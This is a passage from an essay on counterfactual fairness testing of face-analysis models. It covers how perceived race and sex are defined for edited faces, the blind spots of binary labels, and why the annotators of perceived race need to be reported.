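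Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perception altogether, because a researcher still has to say what race is before saying what people perceive. Rejecting it altogether seems too strong for a narrow audit. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves point out that an anthropologist could study how people react to supposed witches without believing in witches. But the anthropologist would need to know what those people associate with witches.

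A practical response is to make three versions of each face. The first changes only the facial features, the second also changes make-up, and the third changes hair length too. If the flip rates were 3%, 5% and 12%, readers who disagree about which features should change with sex could each find the relevant figure, and they would see that hair length had the largest effect.

### Binary labels

Most of these tests also require every person to have one of a few labels. Jung and colleagues use "sex" instead of "gender" because they edit visible physical traits and don't want to imply anything about identity. They acknowledge that a binary label cannot fully represent even those traits, and ask others not to use their datasets to classify people by gender.

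A binary test can miss unfair treatment of people who don't clearly fit either label. Suppose a hiring model gives the same face a score of 0.8 when it looks clearly masculine, 0.8 when it looks clearly feminine and 0.3 when it looks androgynous. Comparing only the masculine and feminine versions gives a flip rate of zero, because their scores are identical. Editing tools with a sliding scale can produce the faces in between, but a filter that keeps only convincing changes of sex may remove them.

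With two race labels, each face has one counterfactual, while with seven it has six. A model could treat five of those six the same as the original and one differently. More labels make the test more detailed, but they don't solve the problem of deciding which label each person should get.

Judging race by appearance can be difficult even for people whose job is to do it. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 court case about whether a North Carolina sheriff's office discriminated against Hispanic drivers. An expert witness had two observers watch the roads and count the traffic violators who looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the evidence because the expert had given no standard for deciding who looked Hispanic, yet he suggested that identifying Black drivers was more reliable. Face datasets that use perceived race also depend on observers, so their makers need to report who judged the faces,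 what instructions they had and how often they disagreed.
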